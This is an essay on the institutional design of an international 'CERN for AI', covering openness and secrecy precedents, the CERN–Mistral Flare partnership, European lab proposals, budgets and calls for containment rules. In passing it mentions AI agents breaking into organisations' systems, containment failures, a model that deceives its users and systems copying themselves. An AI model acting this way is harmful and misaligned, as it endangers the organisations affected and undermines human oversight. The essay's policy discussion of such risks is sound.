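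Other kinds of exclusive right may do less damage. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Williams and Bhaven Sampat compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Unlike Celera's contracts, gene patents had no measurable effect on later research. One possible reason is that a patent makes the information public, so scientists can often start work and deal with the licence later.

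AI companies' secrecy about training methods goes further than either arrangement, because outsiders can't see the methods at all. But AI secrets may not last as long. Open-weight models tend to catch up with the best closed ones within months, whereas the Celera genes stayed restricted for up to two years. It is unclear whether each secret does more or less harm than Williams estimated.

### Whether competition hastened the public project

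Celera's defenders reply that the genome would have taken longer without it. The dates partly support this. In 1998 the public project was due to finish in 2005. Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the British centre. By October, American planners had brought the finishing date forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

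The public project would have sped up somewhat even without Celera, because both sides used a new generation of automated sequencing machines. Celera's parent company made the machines and sold them to the public centres.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the effect. The Celera genes made up about 6 per cent of the nearly 28,000 in Williams's sample. If research on them was 25 per cent lower for eight years, the loss was about

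0.06 × 0.25 × 8 years = 0.12 years

of research on the whole genome, or roughly six weeks. If Celera brought the public sequence forward by more than that, research as a whole may have gained. The calculation treats all genes as equally important and assumes that research proceeds at a steady pace after a gene becomes public, so it can't settle the matter. It does show that a 20 to 30 per cent loss on a few genes is compatible with a net benefit from the race.

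Governments might have got the same speed by spending more money themselves. The race helped the public because the public project had enough money to respond and kept releasing all its data. A research body that competed with today's AI companies would usually have less money than they do, as Celera had less than the public project. Unlike the public project, the companies have not promised to publish within 24 hours.

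### Easing restrictions on patented mice

The genes in Williams's study began under different rules, but *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and three co-authors, examines a case in which the rules changed while research was under way. It covers two technologies to which the chemical company DuPont held rights: the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and Cre-lox, a technique for switching off a chosen gene in particular tissues of a mouse.

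Academic researchers had complained about DuPont's terms, which restricted the sharing of mice and could give the company a claim on later commercial products. The NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont in 1998 for Cre-lox and in 1999 for the OncoMouse. Academics could then use and share the mice for non-commercial research with much less paperwork, while DuPont kept its commercial rights.

Murray and her co-authors measured research by counting later papers that cited the papers in which scientists had first described each mouse. Citations change over time for many reasons, so they compared the affected mice with other laboratory mice that the agreements didn't cover:

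effect = (change for the affected mice) − (change for the other mice)

If annual citations to an affected mouse rose from 10 to 15 while those to a comparable mouse rose from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be 3 citations a year. The method works if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Easier access brought in researchers who had not worked with these mice before, and the research became more varied. Scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice as a result. This bears directly on the standard argument for exclusive rights, that people will invent less if others can use their inventions cheaply.

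However, academic laboratories created many of these mice, and academics have other reasons to invent, such as credit and grants. DuPont also kept its rights over commercial use. The study therefore doesn't show that a company would keep investing if it lost all its exclusive rights. It is better evidence for a limited arrangement in which outside scientists get cheap access to a company's technology and the company keeps its market.

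Structured access to AI models could work the same way. A developer could let academics run experiments on a model's internal activity and publish what they found, while forbidding them to build a competing product. The mouse study suggests that loosening such terms would attract new people and new kinds of questions. The body could test this by opening one model to many researchers, keeping the old terms for a similar model, and comparing the work that followed.

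### How far the comparison with AI holds

Particle physics has little immediate commercial value, so CERN gave up little by meeting its duty to publish. When CERN produces something a company might buy, it asks for confidentiality, considers a patent and occasionally grants an exclusive licence. Frontier AI has commercial value in almost every field, so these exceptions would apply constantly at an AI laboratory with CERN's policies. The laboratory would need to state in advance which results it would publish regardless of their commercial value, with safety findings among the highest priorities.

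Military value creates a similar problem. CERN's members seldom need their right to withhold information for security reasons, because facts such as the mass of a particle have no military use. But governments may treat the most interesting facts about a frontier model, such as how well it breaks into computer networks, as security information. This concern prompted the White House's reported request in 2026 that companies keep new models from British testers. If the members of an AI laboratory had the same right as CERN's, they could withhold much of what the laboratory was set up to study.

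Publication is also riskier for AI models than it was for the human genome. Someone who wants to do harm with a gene sequence still needs a laboratory, materials and skill, while someone with a model's weights needs only a computer to run an agent that can carry out an attack itself. The Bermuda rule of release within 24 hours could suit test results, benchmark scores or data on how people use AI, but it would be reckless for the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities.

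Even geneticists don't release all their data. In 2008, researchers showed that they could tell from published summary statistics whether a particular person's DNA was in a study. The NIH then moved such data from open websites to a system in which scientists had to apply for access. In 2005, publishing the reconstructed genome of the 1918 influenza virus was controversial because someone might use it to make the virus. Geneticists remained generally committed to open data after these cases, which suggests that a research body can restrict its most dangerous material without giving up openness.

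AI hardware ages much faster than a particle accelerator. The CERN Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it produced its first collisions in 2009, and an upgraded version is due to start work around 2030. A large AI data centre will need new chips several times over such a period. A $1 billion accelerator that lasts 25 years loses an average of $40 million of its value a year, whereas $1 billion of chips that last five years lose $200 million a year, and the body has to keep raising that money to maintain the same computing capacity.

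Computing centres are at least quicker to build. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider over a decade, whereas an AI laboratory can add chips and servers in small units. It could begin with rented computers and expand as it learned what it needed. CERN's system of regular contributions would suit the laboratory better than a large founding grant, which would pay for only one generation of chips.

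CERN also owns an instrument that physicists can't find anywhere else, which gives scientists a reason to work there and governments a reason to keep funding it. Someone who wants to study a frontier model, by contrast, can join a company, use an open-weight model or work at a national institute. An international AI laboratory that lacked the best models would not give scientists and governments the same reasons to take part.

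In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the legal scholar Frazier (2024) concludes that a "CERN for AI" is unlikely to work in practice, given CERN's unusual origins and the nature of particle physics. He still wants an international body to study the risks of AI, because few countries could provide enough data, compute and expertise alone. But he considers a panel like the IPCC more feasible, since it needs fewer resources and suits research spread across many places. His objection applies less to a network of laboratories like the Human Genome Project, which pooled work from many places without moving the scientists.

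AI safety research can be divided in this way when the parts are separate, such as tests in different languages or attempts to correct different faults. A single investigation into why one model deceives its users is harder to divide, especially if only one company has the model. The public genome centres, by contrast, could study human DNA without Celera's permission.

### Secrets in public laboratories

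Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, was a public laboratory that published almost nothing during the war. The University of California managed it for the government from 1943. Censors read the scientists' letters, and the scientists' families received mail at a post office box in Santa Fe. The secrecy served a military purpose, since nobody there hoped to profit from a patent on the bomb, and public funding made it easier to enforce.

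The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, nevertheless insisted that its scientists be able to discuss each other's work. The army would have preferred to tell each group only what it needed to know, but Oppenheimer held regular meetings where researchers from different groups explained their problems. An AI laboratory that handled dangerous models could do the same, letting vetted staff talk freely with each other while strictly controlling what left the building.

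Such secrecy can fail in two ways. First, insiders can leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist authorized to work at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 closely followed the American design. Spying would be at least as hard to prevent at an international laboratory with staff from many countries. Second, rivals can learn from what scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If an AI laboratory that normally published everything suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, its rivals would know which subject to investigate.

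Some secrecy makes research better. CERN's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, keep their unfinished analyses from each other so that each can check the other's results independently. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012, and physicists were more confident in the discovery because neither team had followed the other. Two groups evaluating an AI model could work separately for the same reason and publish both sets of results when they finish.

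CERN requires its authors to publish their original research open access. But in 2020 the teams at the Large Hadron Collider agreed to start releasing research-quality data only about five years after the period in which they collected it, which gives them time to analyse it first. The Human Genome Project's centres released raw data almost immediately. An AI body with a duty to publish would have to specify whether that duty covered papers, test data or models, and how soon each had to appear.

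### CERN's agreement with Mistral

CERN now has to apply its own rules to AI. On 15 October 2026, CERN announced that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral AI to develop models for scientific discovery. CERN has the data and the knowledge of physics, and Mistral has experience in training large models.

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record many electrical signals when protons collide. Physicists currently use a chain of specialised programs to work out which particles produced the signals. The new model, Flare, would learn the whole chain and handle several of its tasks, such as identifying particles, flagging unexpected signals and evaluating designs for future detectors. CERN expects ten times as many collisions after its upgrade, so it needs better tools within a few years.

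The partners plan to train Flare on billions of simulated collisions. Because researchers know which particles they put into a simulation, they can tell the model whether it got the answer right. But KultureGeek's *CERN et Mistral préparent Flare* warns that the model could copy the simulation's mistakes or miss a phenomenon that doesn't resemble its training data. Physicists hoping to discover something new would have to check the model against established methods.

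CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partnership would produce AI capabilities that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". The partners have not said who will own the model, under what licence they will share it, or whether anyone will be able to download the weights. They have also not disclosed a budget or timeline, according to CNA, or the model's size or design, according to KultureGeek. CNA reports that Mistral gets access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets, but it isn't clear whether this means only the simulated collisions or also some of CERN's million terabytes of stored experimental data.

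Under CERN's policy, the results of joint research should belong to the partner that generated them, and the partners may consider joint ownership if they developed them together. When one partner provides the data and the other trains the model, it is hard to say which of them generated it. The policy covers software and know-how but doesn't mention model weights. Whoever owns the results, the policy guarantees CERN free use of them for its own scientific programme. A university that wanted to use Flare for something else would have no such guarantee unless the contract provided one.

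CDO Magazine reported that Mistral also has a contract with Luxembourg's defence ministry to help its armed forces use AI, which raises the question of whether the company's work with CERN could have military uses. A model of particle collisions would be of little use to soldiers, and nothing suggests that the partners have such a use in mind. But Mistral's experience of training models on complicated detector signals might carry over to military work. CERN can refuse to license a technology to an army, but Mistral's engineers would still keep what they had learned.

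CERN's 1953 Convention may limit what the partners can keep private. If a trained model counts as a result of CERN's "experimental and theoretical work", CERN has to make it generally available, even if Mistral objects. If the model is only a tool, like a magnet or a computer program, CERN may license it in the usual way. CERN would do best to settle the question in the contract before it hands over the data, while Mistral still has a reason to compromise.

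## One body or several, and whether to build its own models

CERN mainly does physics, whereas an AI research body might do safety research, build scientific consensus and provide access to models. Its founders would have to decide whether a single organisation should do all three, and whether it should build frontier models of its own.

### How the functions help one another

Ho and colleagues presented their four institutions as idealised models and thought some of them might merge. They called the Commission on Frontier AI and the AI Safety Project "an obvious pairing". The Commission could start doing research to supplement its assessments, or the Project could summarise the field as it worked and gradually become the place where governments looked for a consensus. The Frontier AI Collaborative would probably study the safety of the systems it distributed, so with more money it could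 become a leading safety laboratory.

Combining the work in one body could save considerable effort and money. A team that adapts a model to Hausa has to test it in Hausa, and safety researchers need the same tests. Clinics and schools that use the model will report failures that nobody in a laboratory thought of. Researchers who have tried to repeat published experiments can tell the people writing a scientific assessment which results held up. A single organisation could also negotiate research access and a bulk price with each developer at the same time, and might get better terms on both.

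### Where they conflict

A consensus assessment needs evidence that readers can check, but much of the best evidence about frontier models is confidential. A researcher who has tested an unreleased model might know that a sentence in the draft is wrong but be unable to explain why. The body could keep the assessment's writers away from secret material, but it would lose the advice of its best-informed staff. It could instead let a few cleared reviewers check the draft in private, but readers would have to trust them.

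Membership causes a similar problem, because no single list of members could suit all three bodies. Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographical representation on the Commission. They suggested restricting membership of the Safety Project to protect companies' models, and they considered excluding states from the Collaborative if those states were likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

A rough calculation shows why numbers matter. If each member state has a 2 per cent chance per year of leaking a secret that it holds, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* members is

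1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking sensitive information, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent with 10 members and 87 per cent with 100. Better security could lower the 2 per cent, and Ho and colleagues suggested dividing sensitive information so that no participant holds all of it. But the states with the least access would then have less reason to believe the findings.

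The last conflict is between promoting a technology and judging its risks. An organisation that measures its success by how many people use its model has a reason to doubt evidence that the model is dangerous. Governments have already faced this conflict in nuclear power.

### Two nuclear precedents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had two jobs since 1957. It spreads peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as electricity generation and cancer treatment, and it checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections partly because they get help with nuclear technology in return, so each job makes the other politically easier.

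Helping countries with nuclear safety can also conflict with preventing the spread of weapons. In 2006 Iran wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. Safety advice would have made an accident less likely, but this type of reactor also produces plutonium that could be used in a bomb. The agency's board left the project out of its aid programme.

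Such cases are fairly rare, because IAEA inspectors mostly compare the nuclear material they find with what a country has declared. They don't have to judge whether nuclear power is safe enough to be worth having.

The US Atomic Energy Commission did have to make that judgement. From 1954 it was responsible for both encouraging a commercial nuclear industry and licensing reactors. A study it published in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill as many as 3,400 people. Companies then started planning larger reactors, and in 1964 the commission began updating the study. The early results pointed to many more deaths, and the commission decided not to publish them. The papers became public only in 1973.

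The commission had a reasonable argument for caution, because the study described a worst case and nobody could say how unlikely it was. But the figures would also have hurt an industry the commission had spent a decade promoting, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason mattered more.

The commission had tried to separate the two jobs internally. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, but that director still answered to the commissioners who promoted the industry. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency took over research and development. Congress also gave the regulator its own research office, so that it would not have to rely entirely on the promoters' findings.

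After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. Separating the organisations had removed the formal conflict of interest, but many of the same people were still doing the work.

### A danger in the body's own model

Suppose an international body adapts an open-weight model to a dozen languages and runs it for 2,000 clinics. One of its researchers finds that the model can break into the records software most of the clinics use. A repair will take two weeks, and the body's donor conference is six weeks away.

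If one organisation does everything, a researcher who discovers an attack on the service tells the head of safety, who tells the director. Engineers can shut it down the same afternoon, and few people need to know how the attack works. But the director decides whether to switch the service off, when to warn the clinics that use it, and whether the finding appears in the body's next assessment.

Some invented figures show why the director might wait. Suspending the service costs the clinics $100,000 a day, or $1.4 million for the two weeks of repairs. Leaving it on unrepaired carries a 1 per cent chance each day of an attack that would cost them $50 million. Over the 42 days before the conference, the expected loss is

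(1 − 0.99⁴²) × $50 million ≈ $17 million

The clinics would prefer the suspension, since they would suffer the harm from an attack. But the body might lose $10 million in pledges if bad news came out before the conference, so a director who thinks only of the budget will wait. The director also has a respectable excuse, since publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it can help attackers.

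Now suppose that the laboratory, the distributor and the assessment panel are separate organisations. The laboratory makes the discovery and informs the distributor, which has to repeat the test before it acts. This takes time and means that more people learn how the attack works. The distributor has the same reason to delay as the director had, but it can't suppress the finding, because the laboratory can publish it after an agreed deadline. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

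The laboratory is biased too, because it gains attention and funding from alarming discoveries and is not harmed when 2,000 clinics lose a service. It may therefore exaggerate the danger or publish too early. A panel can weigh the two accounts, but probably too late to affect the first decision. The UN panel took 67 days to publish its brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

Under either arrangement, the model's developer and others who have downloaded it also need a warning. A director who is worried about pledges should not be the one to decide when they get the warning.

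As a compromise, the body could keep research and distribution together but let the head of safety suspend a service without the director's consent. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests this would not be enough if the same board were responsible for both promotion and safety. An outside assessor should also have the right to see every serious finding by a fixed date, whether or not the body is ready to publish it.

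### European plans for a "CERN for AI"

The case is harder if the body built the model itself, because it would have its own engineers' work and a large investment to defend. Several proposals would have the body build its own models.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build a laboratory that could compete with the leading companies. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, published under the name International Center for Future Generations, put the budget at €30–35 billion over three years for computing infrastructure on a competitive scale. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* called for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips at no more than five linked sites. Each superchip contains two graphics processors, so the laboratory would have about 400,000.

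*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory with two tracks. On one, programme directors would have wide freedom to fund universities and companies, as managers do at ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. On the other, in-house teams would do the work that requires tight security and a fast exchange of ideas. The laboratory would study how models work internally and how to make them reliable, scale up promising methods into advanced systems, and develop applications and hardware.

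Member countries would keep ultimate control. One board of independent experts would check that the work served the laboratory's mission, and another would advise on scaling and deployment. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later at a lower tier, without access to the most sensitive technology.

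This structure handles the conflict between membership and security fairly well, but its funding creates another problem. Petropoulos and colleagues expect some income from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity, and Reddel and Pataki suggest paying dividends to participating companies and countries when models make money. Shareholders who expect dividends have commercial reasons to keep the best methods private. In the case of the 2,000 clinics, they would also have a reason to keep the service running.

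The European Commission's own programme is much narrower. Its scientific advisers recommended a distributed institute to help academics use AI in their research. Science|Business reported that critics called the idea too narrow, too spread out and lacking a concrete budget. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* described it as a "virtual institute". Science|Business (2025) reported that the pilot came with €107 million in calls for research proposals.

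RAISE has since become a channel for donations as well. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and others pledged support through the scheme in October 2026, and this support can include models, computing capacity, data and training. The donations could help a biologist who needs a better model, but they do little for someone who wants to examine whether the model is dangerous, and the donors decide what to give.

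Irgens and Hoos, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission in *The European Commission is playing with words* of borrowing CERN's name and diluting its meaning. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to build a real CERN for AI, which CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as a single, publicly governed centre with its own treaty. They are right that a set of grants has little in common with CERN. A large training run needs many thousands of chips working closely together, which scattered grants can't provide. Much safety research doesn't need a cluster like that, though, so the main reason for a single centre is to build large models.

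EFAI, the laboratory that seven European states launched in December 2026, falls between these plans. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes its purpose as research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The computing time that its member states are considering would keep about 11,400 processors busy, less than 3 per cent of the number in Reddel and Pataki's plan. Its founders present it as a "sovereign" project, but one founding partner is the American chipmaker AMD.

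### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources but little chance of reaching the frontier alone. The lead drafter came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Hoos and Bengio are both co-authors.

They start from the premise that a country that relies on American or Chinese models may lose access to them or have to accept worse terms, while a country that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. The US order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that the risk of losing access is real.

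Pooling works because the cost of developing a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If *n* countries split the development cost *F* equally, and a country's own users make *u* requests that cost *c* each to answer, that country pays

*F* / *n* + *cu*

If ten members split the cost of a $20 billion development programme equally, each would pay $2 billion, plus the cost of running the model at home. Ten separate national programmes would cost $200 billion in total and produce ten models that did much the same thing.

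The partnership would start far behind in computing capacity. Abecassis and colleagues count AI computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In October 2025, the United States had 1,079,000 and China had 231,000, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7 per cent of the American total. The blueprint relies on planned European computing centres and on methods like those that let the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to the frontier for less money.

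Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That overstates how many the partnership could readily recruit, because the figure includes people who have already left for American companies and whom it would have to persuade to come home.

Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. The blueprint argues against them mostly because it expects security agencies to block the release of the most capable models, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. If that happens, countries without their own frontier model will be at a serious disadvantage. But as long as open models stay about four months behind closed ones, it is hard to justify spending tens of billions of dollars to close the gap.

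### Merging the leaders, or allowing only one laboratory

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI and a co-author of the 2023 taxonomy, wants to bring the existing leaders together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a civilian project that would start with a few companies and countries and eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI.

His plan, which he calls "5-4-5", depends on the order of its steps. The partners would first reach level 5 security for model weights, the highest level on RAND's scale. Next they would work out how to reach the highest of four levels of AI safety. They would build systems at the top level of capability, and distribute smaller versions around the world, only after completing both steps. He argues that if they pooled their knowledge of how to build powerful models before securing it, someone would probably steal the results.

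Brundage would keep the model weights secret, but not the project itself. Outsiders would know who could change a model's behaviour, and whistleblowers could expose false claims by the project's leaders. He also suggests testing whether the project could divide its technical secrets among different teams, so that no single defector could take them all. He admits that dividing them might make it too hard for outsiders to trust the project. Government security agencies would regularly attack the project's defences to find weak points, which could make other countries suspect that those agencies controlled the project.

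The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. MAGIC would be highly secure, focus on safety, and share the benefits among its members.

A monopoly removes both the pressure of competition and the outside checks that competition provides. If MAGIC's researchers misjudged the safety of their model, no other laboratory would have a comparable system on which to discover the error. Members would also have to detect secret projects elsewhere. The United States and China would have to close their companies' most valuable research programmes before either could be sure that the other had done the same.

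| Proposal | What it would build | Money or computing power | What it would keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy frontier models | €30–35 billion over three years | Sensitive work by in-house teams |
| RAISE | No frontier model; supports AI in science | €107 million in initial calls, plus pledges | Little of its own |
| EFAI | New kinds of model, for example of the physical world | More than €1 billion, partly in kind | Undecided; its founders speak of open science |
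| Bridge-power partnership | Frontier models | Pooled national computing centres, with tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Depends on rules its members agree |
| Brundage's merger | The world's most advanced models, after security and safety work | Pooled resources of companies and states | Weights and perhaps some methods |
| MAGIC | The only models at the frontier | Contributions from member states | Most technical work |

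### What the budgets would buy in 2026

Frontier spending has risen steeply since these plans were costed. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The budget in the Centre for Future Generations' plan works out at €10–12 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of that. The companies' figure includes data centres that serve customers or have nothing to do with frontier models, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

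A fairer comparison is with the cost of a single leading project. Abecassis and colleagues published these projections in November 2025:

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

On these figures, €30–35 billion would pay for a leading cluster in any one year from 2026 to 2028 and leave money for staff and training. But a laboratory that wanted a new leading cluster in each of those years would need about $37 billion for the hardware alone, which is roughly the whole budget. If governments took two years to negotiate, the price would also rise, because a leading cluster in 2028 would cost 3.6 times the $5.7 billion needed for one in 2026.

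EFAI's first billion euros would cover about one leading training run at 2026 prices, and its partners will spread most of the money over five years. That budget may be enough for the new methods EFAI wants to study. RAISE's €107 million would pay for roughly a tenth of such a run.

An international body would face obstacles besides funding. RAND assessed its five concepts of a "CERN for AI" with Porter's five forces, a method companies use to judge how hard it will be to make money in an industry. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND used them to assess how much value a public organisation could add and what would stand in its way.

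The prospects for an international laboratory that builds frontier models are discouraging. It would have to compete with companies for researchers and rely on the few suppliers that control advanced chips. More public and private laboratories keep entering the field, and governments and other users can turn to open-weight models or buy from a company instead.

A laboratory that builds its own models depends mostly on chipmakers. One that only tests models has fewer rivals and needs fewer chips, but it depends mostly on the companies that own the models, and they can refuse access.

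### The case for rules first

Some critics think a new international laboratory would put more pressure on AI companies to skip safety checks. Suppose one company leads its nearest rival by six months. It can stop for a four-month safety check and still be two months ahead. If an international laboratory starts up only two months behind the company, the same pause would leave the company two months behind the laboratory. The company then has a stronger reason to skip the check, and the laboratory may face the same pressure because governments are waiting for results.

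A laboratory a year behind would hardly affect the leader's decision, though it could still help others catch up by publishing its methods. This objection would therefore grow stronger as the laboratory came closer to the frontier.

The critics also argue that a laboratory would take years to build, while AI agents have already broken into real organisations' systems. These break-ins prompted the open letter of 13 October 2026, in which about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment.

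The signatories want developers to begin by keeping frontier models "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) and under independent oversight. Companies would have to report every serious containment failure to the new body, which would eventually make its register public. The scientists asked organisations that build or test models with hacking abilities to adopt strict standards immediately, before governments agree on the body. They argued that voluntary promises were not enough. The White House accord that six companies had signed in September had no formal means of enforcement.

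Much of this requires no new science. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the signatories described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Engineers already know how to disconnect a computer from the internet. A government has its priorities wrong if it funds a laboratory to study the problem for five years when it could require that precaution now.

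In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians called for broader limits, in the form of binding international "red lines" by the end of 2026 (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). These would forbid certain uses of AI, such as controlling nuclear weapons, and certain behaviour, such as a system copying itself without human involvement. Countries could draft the limits, scientists could turn them into standards that inspectors can verify, and a treaty could follow. No such treaty exists yet, and the deadline is weeks away.

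A month later more than 1,000 people signed a statement against developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They wanted a ban until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. Stuart Russell, a signatory, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

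### Replies to the critics

The objection about the race applies to a body that builds frontier models. A safety laboratory that tests other developers' models would not add a competitor, nor would an expert panel or a programme that buys access to models. Some of the laboratory's research could still help developers make their models more capable, but so could safety research done anywhere else.

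Brundage accepts that a race is dangerous, but sees this as a reason to merge the competitors. If the leader and every rival within a year of it joined one project, the project could pause for almost a year without losing its lead. This works only if the leading companies take part. A merger of the laboratories in fourth, fifth and sixth place might produce the new competitor that critics fear. Brundage thinks the main obstacle to support is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries.

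Rules also depend on research. A regulator can require an air gap today, but it can't enforce a rule that a model must be controllable until someone has a reliable test for control. Frazier describes a cycle in which research on risks leads to recommendations, regulators act on them, and the new rules fund research into the remaining questions. The demand for scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence can be met only if someone does the research and assesses the results.

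Ho and colleagues expected international rule-making to be difficult in its own right. Standards take a long time to negotiate, and states may refuse inspections because they fear exposing secrets or suspect others of cheating. Negotiators never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons, for example. AI may be easier to monitor as long as frontier training needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide. States could also refuse to import AI from countries that don't meet the standards, much as they can bar flights from countries without international aviation certification.

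Not everyone agrees that new international rules are necessary. Report noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. He may be right about the cause, but containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures. A few days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Commission's powers under the Act would probably be of little help with an experiment in California on an unreleased model.

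Many people who want rules also want research. In October 2023, Bengio and others called for a treaty that would set a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any one model, create a "CERN for AI safety", and set up a separate commission to check compliance, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). The scientists behind the 2026 letter also asked for more work on safety and containment, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Governments can require known precautions now while researchers look for better ones.

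Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and collect incident reports. The board would need independent researchers to advise it on whether a model was safe to release. A laboratory that built its own frontier models would be judging its own products and its competitors'. That is a worse conflict of interest than the one Congress ended in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.
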